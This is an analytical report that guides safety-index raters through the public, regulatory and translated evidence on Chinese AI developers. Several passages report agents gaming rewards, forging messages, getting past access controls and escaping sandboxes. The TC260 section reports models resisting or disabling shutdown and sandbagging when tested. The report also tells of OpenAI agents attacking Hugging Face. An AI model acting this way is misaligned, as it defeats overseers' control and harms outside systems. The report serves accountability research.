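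*DeepSeek-V4* contains no safety test results in its evaluation chapters. Lack of space is an unlikely reason, because DeepSeek describes its benchmarks in great detail and even explains that some scores for two competitors are missing because their services were too busy to respond. It seems that DeepSeek either ran no safety tests on V4 that it considered worth reporting or preferred not to publish the results, but we can't tell which from the technical report.

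The fourth source is a press report, *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, in which Chang and Hsiao relayed a story from the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, in September 2025. Unnamed sources had told the newspaper that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of frontier risks without publishing it. The scope and date of the evaluation were unknown, and DeepSeek could not be reached for comment. tech360.tv also mentions that DeepSeek had evaluated "frontier risks", but this is probably based on the same story, so a rater should not count it as a second confirmation.

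Chang and Hsiao cite Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a nonprofit in Singapore, on a possible reason for the secrecy. According to Sun, OpenAI and Anthropic publish risk assessments partly to support fundraising, while Chinese companies avoid publicising risks because regulators and investors at home may be reluctant to accept a model that looks risky. If so, DeepSeek's lack of published safety evidence is partly a result of its incentives and reveals less about its safety practices. The explanation is plausible, but it would apply equally to a company that had run no tests.

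The table shows how each source would enter a rater's file on V4.

| Source | Models covered | Code | Indicator it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature paper on R1 | R1 and V3 | Specific result, on harmful speech | Independent review of safety evaluations, if the rater assesses model families |
| Chinese-language page | DeepSeek's models in general | General claim | Dangerous-capability evaluations: a note on red-teaming, but no credit |
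| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4 | No safety results in this document | Internal monitoring and control: evidence that staff use V4, none that anyone monitors them |
| Press report | Unknown, but earlier than V4 | Third party's report | Dangerous-capability evaluations: a note at company level |

None of this would justify a passing grade for V4 in Risk Assessment, but it would make the entry on biological risk more useful. Instead of "Not Mentioned", a rater could write that the V4 technical report has no section on safety tests, that DeepSeek claims in general terms to red-team its models, and that a newspaper reported an unpublished evaluation of frontier risks in 2025.

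### What Chinese papers disclose about agents that misbehave

DeepSeek has been more open about its agents than about weapons. In September 2026 it published a paper on DSec, the sandbox platform. *DeepSeek新论文摊牌DSec* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that DeepSeek admits in the paper that its agents learned to cheat during training. They searched leftover files for answers, forged messages between programs and got around access controls. DeepSeek restricts what programs in the sandbox may do and which websites they may reach, but acknowledges that no single mechanism can prevent all misbehaviour.

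All of DeepSeek's agent training from V3.2 to V4.1 ran on DSec, so some of this may have happened while the company was training V4. DeepSeek described the platform at length in the V4 report without mentioning any cheating. The evidence came out five months later in a paper about computer infrastructure, which a rater looking for safety documents could easily skip. A rater could also easily skip *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), because its title is about compressing a model's working memory, but DeepSeek reports in it that agents often attempt reward hacking or crash their environment.

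Reward hacking means that a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and used points to measure its progress. The agent learned to beat human players' scores by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same three targets, without ever finishing the race.

Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reviewed what Chinese developers disclosed about such behaviour in their 2026 technical papers. The table summarises his findings by company.

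| Developer | What it disclosed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | An agent reached the code-sharing site GitHub by another route after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems | Colville considers DeepSeek the most forthcoming |
| Z.ai and Xiaomi | Agents used network access that their sandboxes allowed to look for answers outside the test | No evidence of a break-out from a secure sandbox |
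| Moonshot | Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems in early testing | Any tendency to leave the sandbox in search of answers |
| MiniMax | Reward hacking in mathematical proofs and in the creation of realistic chatbots | Whether it extended to attempts to escape the sandbox |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 made some attempts to leave its sandbox for answers, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to do so | Whether the attempts succeeded |

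The Alibaba result comes from a comparison that also included models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Alibaba competes with Z.ai, so an outsider should repeat the test before anyone relies on the ranking. Alibaba's admission about its own model is more credible because it was against the company's interest. In July, FLI had already credited Alibaba Cloud with disclosing such tendencies more transparently than its peers.

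Moonshot's case is a good reason not to treat a developer's silence as evidence that its model behaves well. In August, the American start-up Frontier Security tested Kimi K3 in a sandbox it had misconfigured, which let the model reach selected websites, including GitHub. Kimi K3 went straight to GitHub. Moonshot had written about its trouble controlling the agent but had not mentioned this tendency.

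None of the papers reports that an agent broke out of a properly secured sandbox or caused a security incident at another organisation, and no outside evaluator has produced evidence of either. Colville warns against taking much comfort from this. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. The United States has no comprehensive federal requirement for public disclosure either, but when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the public learned about it first from Hugging Face and then from OpenAI. Colville argues that disclosure by developers or victims is less reliable in China. Z.ai, for example, removed a public list of software vulnerabilities that its model had found and now plans to publish them through state databases.

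These papers are therefore useful evidence of what companies noticed and chose to publish, but a poor basis for counting incidents. If an index lowered DeepSeek's grade because of its admissions, it would reward MiniMax for saying less. The evidence fits FLI's indicator on internal monitoring and control better than its indicator on major safety incidents. DeepSeek describes both the misbehaviour and the restrictions it put in place, while the incidents indicator concerns serious actual or potential harm from a company's products, which doesn't normally include cheating inside a sandbox.

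### An order of search and a point to stop

It makes sense to begin with the documents most likely to contain specific results and leave the scattered ones until last:

1. Read the technical report and model card for the release, and any safety document to which they refer.
2. Look for other papers by the same company, including journal versions of earlier reports and papers on infrastructure. In DeepSeek's case, this step leads to the Nature paper and the DSec paper.
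3. Search the company's Chinese website, including its user agreement and any page on how it trains its models.
4. Go through the company's WeChat accounts from the release of the model to the cut-off date.
5. For a listed company, read the relevant parts of the prospectus and the latest annual and sustainability reports.
6. Search for talks, interviews and job advertisements, with a time limit that is the same for every company, because this material has no natural end.

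The rater can stop searching on an indicator once a primary source gives a specific result for the release under assessment. A general claim or a press report is not enough to stop, but it can help in choosing search terms for the remaining steps. If nothing specific turns up, the rater should finish the list in English and Chinese and then stop, even if more searching might help a particular company. Otherwise, extra hours spent on DeepSeek alone would make its entries not comparable with Mistral's. If the search for one company reveals a useful new channel, the rater should add it to the list and check it for the others.

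Steps 1 and 2 need repeating shortly before the cut-off, since DeepSeek has twice published important evidence months after releasing a model.

The technical report and the Chinese page have so far yielded no specific result on biological risk for V4. A rater still has to check V4's model card, DeepSeek's other papers, its WeChat account and its public talks before changing the code from "Not searched" to "Not found".

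## What governments and standards bodies hold: filings, registers, standards and industry pledges

DeepSeek's technical report on V4 contains no result on biological risk, but Chinese companies also report to the government. Before a company opens a chatbot to the public in China, it must assess the security of the service and send the authorities a report. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, describes a system of duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Most of the paperwork stays with the authorities, so a rater has to infer what a company probably tested from a register entry and the text of the standards.

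### What a provider submits

Two sets of Chinese rules require providers to file an algorithm or service for the record (bei'an, 备案) with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The duty applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any general chatbot open to the public. The algorithm rules (互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定) took effect in March 2022 and cover software that recommends, ranks or generates content. The generative AI rules (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法) took effect in August 2023 and cover chatbots and other services that produce text, images, sound or video for the public in China. English translations of both titles vary, so it is safer to record the Chinese.

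An algorithm filing has four steps:

1. Within ten working days of starting the service, the company enters its name, the service, the field of application and the type of algorithm in the CAC's online system.
2. It uploads a self-assessment of the algorithm's security, an account of the staff and internal rules responsible for it, and a short text for publication.
3. If the documents are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to issue a filing number and publish the entry.
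4. The company displays the number on its website or app, and updates the filing when the details change.

A chatbot also needs a heavier filing as a generative AI service. The rules themselves mention only a security assessment and the algorithm filing, and the authorities' instructions to applicants fill in the rest:

1. The company tests its training data, its model and its safeguards, and writes a security self-assessment.
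2. It sends this to the cyberspace office of its province with an application form, the user agreement, the rules for people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions.
3. Provincial officials check the documents, try out the model, and pass the case to the CAC for its own review.
4. The CAC adds the service to its public list.

An app that only calls someone else's filed model goes through a lighter procedure, in which the operator registers it with the provincial office. A rater who can't find an app on the national list may therefore need to check a provincial one.

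The generative AI rules do not apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China. DeepSeek could let its engineers use a new model for months before it had to file anything, so the register does not help answer the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) questions about internal deployment.

### What the security self-assessment covers

The self-assessment follows a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which sets basic security requirements for generative AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is based on TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published in February 2024. Companies that filed before November 2025 would have used the earlier document.

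TC260's 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others are discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical information. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. When tested on samples of each, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. If the company does the assessment itself instead of hiring a third party, three of its managers, including its legal representative, sign the report.

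This is a fairly demanding procedure, and for content risks it probably produces better evidence than most companies publish. It produces much less evidence on severe risks. In the 2024 document, TC260 advised providers to watch for models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and for the use of models to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test, number of questions or pass mark for these risks, so a company could complete the assessment without measuring whether its model helps anyone make a weapon.

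In the private part of an algorithm filing, each company has to describe the department responsible for algorithm security, its staff and its procedures. Chinese companies that file therefore need somebody to do this work anyway. FLI's reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud credit for having dedicated safety teams. Before giving such credit, a rater should find out whether the team does more than the filing requires.

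### What a register entry proves

For each generative AI service, the CAC publishes the service's name, company, province, filing number and date. It counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024. For algorithms, it also publishes the company's brief summary of how the algorithm works, where the company uses it and for what purpose. The self-assessments, test questions and results of officials' own tests stay private.

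A register entry proves that the company completed the procedure on a given date. The company probably also ran content tests of the kind in the standard, since it would have been hard to write the self-assessment without them. The entry doesn't show how well the model scored, whether officials asked for changes, or whether anyone tested for severe risks.

The entry also describes a service rather than a model. Z.ai's chatbot 智谱清言 was in the first group of services that the authorities cleared for public release, in August 2023. Z.ai has since released several generations of GLM models, and the 2023 entry is no evidence about tests on any of them.

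For DeepSeek, a rater could use a register entry to support the company's general claim that it red-teams its models, because the filing would have required similar testing for harmful content. The entry would not change DeepSeek's row on biological risk. Under this report's codes, it counts as a "Third party's report", with the regulator as the third party, and the rater should copy the date and filing number.

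The lists may name a subsidiary instead of the parent company, and Alibaba's entries in particular may not carry the name Alibaba Cloud. It is best to search for the Chinese names of both the product and the company, such as 深度求索 for DeepSeek and 智谱 for Z.ai. A missing entry isn't informative if the developer doesn't offer its chatbot in China.

### Which Chinese texts bind companies

The rank of an official Chinese text determines whether a company has to follow it, and so what a rater can infer from it. English news stories often call any such text "rules", whatever its rank.

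| Kind of text | Example | Must companies follow it? | What a rater learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law or ministry rule | The generative AI rules of 2023 | Yes | The company has a duty |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content | Yes | The company has a duty in precise technical terms |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | GB/T 45654-2025 | Not in itself, but regulators refer to it | What a company that filed probably tested |
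| Draft | The planned mandatory standard on the safety of AI agents | Not yet | What officials are considering |
| Policy guidance | The AI Safety Governance Framework | No | Which risks officials recognise |

News coverage sometimes leaves a document's legal rank unclear. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a document on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. The Standard reports that the document requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, but the article calls it a "policy" in one sentence and "rules" in the next. A rater would need to read the Chinese original to tell whether the document is binding, and should describe it as policy until then.

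The mandatory standard on agents is at an early stage. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. If TC260 publishes a draft, companies would not be required to follow it, so one that already meets its requirements would deserve some credit for acting early.

The government may also start producing test results. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), a South China Morning Post article, reported in July that the authorities had begun building a benchmark to evaluate AI models for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Published scores for each model would let raters check the companies' own figures, but outsiders won't be able to do this if officials keep the scores private.

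### Companies' names in drafting lists

The foreword of a Chinese national standard names the organisations and people who drafted it. A rater can use these lists to follow up on FLI's December 2025 remark that DeepSeek had contributed to setting standards on frontier risks.

A company's name in a standard's list of drafters shows that it took part, saw the text early and had some chance to influence it. It doesn't show how much the company contributed, whether it argued for stricter or looser requirements, or whether it follows the standard. Companies also have good commercial reasons to join, since they learn what regulators will expect before their competitors do. Drafting is therefore much better evidence for FLI's indicator on policy engagement than for anything in Risk Assessment.

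The names of individual drafters may be more useful. If a DeepSeek employee helped draft a standard on frontier risks, the rater can search for that person's name in conference programmes and papers.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the most detailed official Chinese account of severe AI risks. According to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the government issued it on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week in Jinan. TC260 published version 1.0 in September 2024 and version 2.0 in September 2025, so raters should check which version a company or analyst cites. Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets these yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI policy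 through a committee with strong technical expertise.

The Framework is guidance. DataGuidance's *China*, a legal overview, describes version 1.0 as neither a mandatory law nor a national standard. In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 says the aim is to build consensus on how to prevent and manage AI risks, which suggests that the Framework's status has not changed.

TC260 sorts risks into three classes: those inherent in the technology, those that arise when people apply it, and wider effects on society, including AI escaping human control. It sets out technical measures for each class, then measures for government and industry, such as regulatory sandboxes where companies can try out new products under supervision. Separate guidelines address the people who develop models, build applications, operate them and use them. Companies should grade risks by the setting in which they use AI, how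 capable it is and how widely people use it, and match their precautions to the grade. TC260 introduced grading principles in version 2.0, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains, and version 3.0 has annexes on grading, AI agents and trustworthy AI.

TC260 has described loss of control more concretely in each version. In 2024, it wrote that it could not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power. In 2025, it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle on preventing loss of control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a longer version of the Reuters story in The Straits Times. In version 3.0, TC260 says industry has already reported models that refused to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script, and models that noticed they were in a test and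 deliberately did worse or hid what they had done. It says others broke out of isolation to improve their test scores and intruded into real outside systems. TC260 names no company, but the last description closely matches the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

TC260 also acknowledges weaknesses in publishing model weights, as Chinese developers mostly do. It warns that others can remove or weaken these models' safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It criticises closed models as well, because the developer alone designs the safeguards and outsiders can hardly audit them.

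The Framework shows raters that Chinese developers cannot plausibly claim to be unaware of these risks. Despite the similar name, it does not replace a company's own safety framework, because a government committee cannot make commitments on the company's behalf. If Alibaba Cloud wrote that it followed the Framework, the right code would be "General claim". A credible entry would need to list the risks the company had graded, the grade it gave each one and what it did as a result.

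The guidelines also have limited value as a source of disclosure. In version 1.0, TC260 asked developers to write detailed reports of their safety tests but did not ask them to publish the reports.

### Industry pledges

China's main industry pledge is the AI Safety Commitments. The AI Industry Alliance, which has close ties to the industry ministry, organised the pledge in December 2024, and seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI. They promised, among other things, to red-team their models, set up safety teams, protect data and infrastructure, and be open about what their models can and cannot do. These promises resemble the ones American companies made to the White House.

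A second round of signing followed in July 2025, without DeepSeek. Its absence doesn't by itself show a retreat, because DeepSeek may have considered its first signature enough, may not have been invited or may have decided against signing. A rater would draw a different conclusion about the company from each explanation, so the rater should note the absence, ask DeepSeek about it and keep the December 2024 signature on file.

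Signing a pledge is weak evidence of a company's conduct, and some pledges are easier to check than others. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies including Zhipu AI and Mistral promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Anyone can check that promise because it has a public result and a deadline. Neither company had published a framework by the time of FLI's 2026 index, so both broke the promise. The Chinese commitments, such as red-teaming, mostly concern activities inside the company, so outsiders can hardly tell whether a signatory keeps them.

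The pledge still gives raters a set of questions that the companies themselves have accepted. A rater could score signatories on them, as Wang and colleagues did with the White House commitments. For DeepSeek, the Nature paper and the Chinese web page would be partial evidence of red-teaming on older models, but the rater would find very little about red-teaming or openness about limits for V4.

If the alliance publishes a report on how signatories have kept their pledges, the rater should first check who supplied the facts. Case studies from the companies would help the rater find further documents, but each would still be a company's claim. An inspection by the alliance would be stronger evidence, though the alliance's members include the companies under inspection.

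FLI's choice of pledges affects scores too. Its 2026 index has five indicators on voluntary commitments: the G7's reporting process, the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments, participation in FLI's own survey and FLI's own statement on superintelligence. The Chinese commitments are not among them, so a Chinese company can sign the pledge most relevant to it at home without earning anything on these indicators. Adding the Chinese pledge would remove this imbalance, but giving credit for the signature alone would reward companies for promises that nobody has checked.

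### Z.ai's list of software vulnerabilities

In August 2026, Z.ai released its model GLM-5.3 and opened a public website for software flaws that its models had helped find. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of which Z.ai considered critical or high in severity. GLM-5.3 ranked third among the models Z.ai compared on a test of exploiting real vulnerabilities, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

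Z.ai called the site's main page *披露账本*, which means "disclosure ledger". A copy from August gives a total of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects:

| Category | Number |
|---|---|
| Critical | 107 |
| High | 990 |
| Medium | 1,286 |
| Low | 53 |
| Already public | 53 |
| Not yet public | 2,383 |

The public entries included flaws in the Linux kernel, Apple's Safari browser and the FreeBSD operating system. Each entry gave the flaw's number in the international CVE catalogue, the Chinese state database CNNVD or both.

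The ledger was unusually informative, but it is unclear how much of the work GLM-5.3 did and how much the specialists who submitted the findings did. According to noze's blog post *GLM-5.3*, the findings came from several teams. Clouditera Security submitted 1,364 of them, or 56%, and a laboratory at Tsinghua University submitted 325. Z.ai's benchmark figures are easier to interpret. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in which a model has to exploit software flaws, GLM-5.3 solved 105, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2, 181 for Fable 5 and 216 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

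Z.ai has since removed the ledger in favour of state databases. Colville reports that Z.ai said the ledger listed only vulnerabilities that were already public. That seems to conflict with a count of 2,383 that were not, unless Z.ai meant that the ledger gave details only for the other 53.

Chinese rules are a likely explanation. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) describes regulations that took effect in September 2021 and require companies to report a software vulnerability to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering it. Researchers may not publish information about a vulnerability before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. They also may not publish code that shows how to exploit it, or exaggerate its severity. Cary and Del Rosso point out that these rules give the Chinese state early knowledge of flaws that its hackers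 could use. In the United States, reporting to software makers is voluntary.

Companies have reason to take the rules seriously. Cary and Del Rosso cite a news report from December 2021 that regulators had suspended Alibaba Cloud after it failed to report Log4j, a severe flaw in widely used software.

Colville sees the removal as a sign that disclosure depends on the government's wishes. That is plausible, but he quotes no explanation from Z.ai. The rules had been in force for almost five years when Z.ai opened the ledger, so the company presumably thought at first that it was complying. It may have changed its mind after hearing from the authorities, or after complaints from the listed projects, which had reason to dislike a public count of their unfixed flaws.

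Whatever the reason, a rater could no longer connect new findings with GLM-5.3, because a state database may record a flaw without saying which company or model found it. Outsiders also can't easily check oddities in the figures now. For example, the page gave the same number for low-severity flaws as for public ones, although its latest public entries were of medium or high severity. A rater who began work in October without the August copy might also conclude that Z.ai had never disclosed anything of the kind.

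The ledger should stay in the file with its date and a note of its removal. It counts towards openness for August and supports the view that GLM models are strong at finding vulnerabilities. It isn't a dangerous-capability evaluation, and its removal isn't evidence that Z.ai has become less careful. If the rules caused the removal, a lower grade would penalise the company for obeying the law.

The release of GLM-5.3 also provided evidence on whether Z.ai uses its knowledge of a model's cyber abilities when deciding whether to release it, a question FLI's 2026 sheet left open for GLM-5. *China's Z.ai disables AI coding assistant features after security issue*, another Reuters story, carried by The Indian Express, reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 after a two-week review and became the first Chinese developer to say openly that it had delayed a model for safety reasons. Evidence of what Z.ai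 tested during those two weeks would matter more than the delay.

The same story shows how a state body can add to the public record. In September, users found that Z.ai's coding assistant, ZCode, had uploaded whole collections of their code to Alibaba Cloud without their consent. Z.ai apologised, disabled the feature and said that it had deleted the data. Users objected that they could not confirm the deletion because only Z.ai held the key to the encrypted files. Z.ai then announced that a standards institute under the industry ministry and the Chinese security company NSFOCUS had checked and found the data gone, and it promised to release their full report soon. Until then, the public has only Z.ai's account of their assessment. If published, the report would be good evidence for FLI's indicators on user privacy and incident response.

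### The Future of Life Institute's summaries of Chinese law

To inform reviewers of these hidden duties, FLI adds a summary of Chinese law and standards to the grading sheet for each domain. Reviewers who know American practice best can learn from it that Chinese companies must file their services, label AI-generated content and report serious incidents to the authorities. Without this summary, a reviewer could mistake the lack of a public incident report from Z.ai for indifference.

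The same law applies to all three Chinese companies, so the summaries do not help reviewers tell them apart. In 2026 Alibaba Cloud received a D- for Governance and Accountability, while Z.ai and DeepSeek received an F. For Safety Frameworks, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai received a D- and DeepSeek an F. These differences must come from evidence about the companies or from the reviewers' judgement. Yet FLI writes of each company that its rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership", which suggests that reviewers gave some credit for legal duties on the assumption that the companies met them.

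That assumption is reasonable for some duties. A chatbot that has been open to the public in China for years has very probably gone through the filing procedure, and the rater can confirm this in the list. For other duties the assumption is weak. A reviewer who read a summary of the vulnerability rules in late 2021 would have supposed that Alibaba Cloud reported flaws like the one in Log4j to the ministry within 48 hours, but it had failed to do so in that case.

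The duties differ in how much outsiders can see:

| Legal duty | What outsiders can see | What a rater can record about the company |
|---|---|---|
| File a public chatbot | An entry in the CAC's list | It completed the procedure on that date |
| Assess the security of the service | Nothing beyond the entry | It submitted an assessment with unknown results |
| Label AI-generated content | The labels in the service itself | Whether the labels were there on the day of the check |
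| Report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities | Nothing, unless somebody chooses to tell the public | The duty only |
| Report software vulnerabilities within 48 hours | Some later entries in state databases | The duty only, unless an entry names the company |

Labelling is the easiest duty to check. Since September 2025, services in China have had to mark AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. A rater can generate an image with Qwen and look for both marks. This test is better evidence of compliance than any statement of the law.

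The filing rules concern services for the public in China, so a reviewer should not give credit under them for models that a company uses only internally. FLI closed its evidence in June 2026, three months before version 3.0 of the Framework, so the summaries cannot cover it. European developers also give regulators documents that the public cannot read.

FLI could fix the main weakness by adding, under the summary, a line of evidence that each company met each duty. For DeepSeek, the line on filing would give the number and date from the CAC's list, and the line on labelling would give the result of a check on its chatbot. The line on incident reports would have to read "duty only", so reviewers who still gave credit for it would know they were assuming compliance.

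## Translating safety documents without changing their meaning

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives its reviewers English summaries of Chinese law. One of the hardest terms to translate is anquan (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". In the 2026 edition, it appears as "Security" in the title of the basic requirements for generative AI services (生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求) and as "Safety" in the title of the AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架). FLI probably copied the English titles that the Chinese issuers use, but a reviewer who can't read Chinese may conclude that the first document is about protecting computers and the second about how AI behaves.

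### Safety or security

The Chinese authors' English title for the 2025 version of the requirements uses the word "security", but the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published its translation as the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). CSET's translators explain in a note that they used "safety" in most places because the authors mainly discuss accidents and unforeseen problems, while "security" suggests protection against deliberate abuse or sabotage.

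This sensible distinction doesn't match how a safety index sorts its indicators. FLI puts help with biological weapons and cyberattacks under Risk Assessment, although both involve deliberate abuse. CSET's English edition of the earlier version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), uses the term "security risks" in its advice on malware and on biological or chemical weapons. A rater who searches that edition for "safety risks" will miss the sentence that matters most for FLI's indicator on dangerous capabilities.

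Word choice can also decide whether a statement counts. If a company writes on its Chinese website that it has a dedicated 安全团队, a translator may call this a "safety team" or a "security team". A "safety team" could earn credit under Safety Frameworks. A "security team" would probably earn nothing, because FLI has no indicator for how well companies protect their model weights, which it explains by noting that companies rarely disclose this. An English reader of FLI's summary can't tell whether the "Alibaba security team" tests models or protects servers.

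The Chinese word 安全 (anquan) can mean safety or security, and the neighbouring words often show which is meant. 网络安全 is cybersecurity, 数据安全 is data security, and 内容安全 is content safety, which means keeping banned or harmful material out of a model's answers. 模型安全 can mean either the safety of a model's behaviour or the security of its files. If the context doesn't make the meaning clear, the rater should leave the word as "anquan" in the working translation and give no credit that depends on one reading.

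Even when "safety" is the right translation, it may not mean what an English reader expects. The industry pledge of December 2024 is titled 人工智能安全承诺, and the official English version uses "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw the pledge as evidence that developers in China and elsewhere agree on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risks. Alex Colville disagrees in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), pointing out that ten of the 17 signatories contributed to the national standard on generative AI, which puts political risks first.

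Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. A set of sample test questions that supplements the standard lists this subject under "undermining national unity". Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave a stock reply about government policy and named no programmes. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. A developer could count the stock replies as successes in a 安全 test.

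Colville's test is small and covers only political content, so it doesn't show that the companies ignore other risks. But it gives raters a good reason to find out what the questions were before counting a high 安全 score towards FLI's safety indicators.

### A short glossary

| Chinese term | Meaning | Likely mistake | Effect on the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 备案 | Filing: a company submits documents and the authority records them | "Licence" | A register entry looks like an official finding that the model is safe |
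| 推荐性标准 | Recommended standard, with the code GB/T | "National standard", which readers take as mandatory | The company gets credit for obeying a rule that doesn't bind it |
| 安全评估 | Safety or security assessment, often by the company itself | "Government security assessment" | The company's own test counts as external testing |
| 失控 | Loss of control, either over an AI system or over dangerous knowledge | Reading every use as AI escaping human control | Evidence about weapons counts towards Existential Safety |
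| 红线 | Red line: a limit that nobody may cross | "Capability threshold" | A slogan earns credit under Safety Frameworks |
| 对齐 | Alignment, usually of a model's behaviour with chosen values | Research on deceptive AI | Content control counts as technical safety research |

Even specialists have trouble translating 备案 ("filing"). Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, write that Article 17 of the 2023 generative AI rules obliges providers to "register" their models and "pass" security assessments. The Chinese text uses 备案 and 开展 ("carry out"). "Pass" is understandable shorthand, since officials review the company's report. "Register" is riskier because it could also refer to 登记, the authorities' term for a lighter procedure for apps that call a filed model. A rater who reads in English that a service is "registered" should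 find out which procedure its operator completed.

Translations of Chinese safety documents often don't say who carried out an assessment. Chinese sentences often leave out the subject, so translators tend to write that "a safety assessment was conducted". Useful words to look for in the original are 自评估 (self-assessment) and 第三方 (third party). If neither appears, it is safer to assume that the company did the assessment, because the filing procedure leaves it to the provider.

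Chinese drafting rules distinguish 应 ("shall", a requirement) from 宜 ("should", a recommendation). In a recommended standard (GB/T), "shall" marks only what a company must do if it claims to meet the standard, even though the word makes the standard look like law. The difference between the two words still matters. In CSET's English edition of the 2024 document, there "shall" be rules for labelling training data on all 31 risks, while in the 2025 edition the rules "should" cover them. If the translators were consistent, the drafters relaxed this requirement. A rater would need to check both Chinese texts before reporting the change.

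"Loss of control" has two senses in version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) discusses both. One passage warns of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which terrorists might obtain through an AI system, and proposes keeping sensitive material out of the training data. Elsewhere, the Framework warns that people may lose control of the AI itself, and the remedies include circuit breakers and a one-click stop. If a company writes that it prevents 失控 (loss of control) by filtering its data, this is evidence about weapons risks, not about FLI's indicator on internal monitoring and control.

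The Chinese term 红线 ("red line") can mean a precise threshold, but it is also a common expression for any legal or political limit. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues describe a risk management framework, published by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI in July 2025, that uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark unacceptable risk. One of its red lines for biology is crossed when a model makes harmful agents easier to acquire and spread, and the framework prescribes benchmarks for testing this. A company that promises to hold firmly to the 安全红线 ("safety red line") has made only a general claim, whereas FLI's indicator on risk analysis asks for measurable thresholds that trigger specific responses.

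FLI also mentions a recommended national standard, still under review, for evaluating the alignment of large language models. A rater should read its test items before counting a result as safety evidence, because a model can align well with required political values and still deceive its users. Technical papers also use 对齐 (alignment) for matching images with captions, which is unrelated to safety.

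Claims about filtered training data also need careful translation. CSET translates 违法不良信息 as "illegal and unhealthy information". In both versions of the requirements, the phrase refers mainly to 29 of the 31 listed content risks. A looser translation, such as "harmful content", could lead a rater to believe that a company had removed information about making weapons from its training data.

### Where official English differs from the Chinese

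Chinese authorities and industry bodies often supply an English title, and sometimes a full English text. These are useful for searching, but they can differ from the Chinese in emphasis or meaning:

| Chinese title | Literal translation | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求 | Basic anquan requirements for generative AI services | Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service |
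| 人工智能安全承诺 | AI anquan commitments | AI safety and security, in the text of the pledge |
| 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 | China AI Development and Safety Research Network | China AI Safety and Development Association |

The third row shows the largest difference. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this body, launched in February 2025, as China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Its English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order. The English name also calls it an "association", which suggests formal membership, while the Chinese term means "research network". A company that takes part may therefore have made less of a commitment than an English reader would suppose. Someone who translates the English name back into Chinese and searches for an association (协会) will not find the body.

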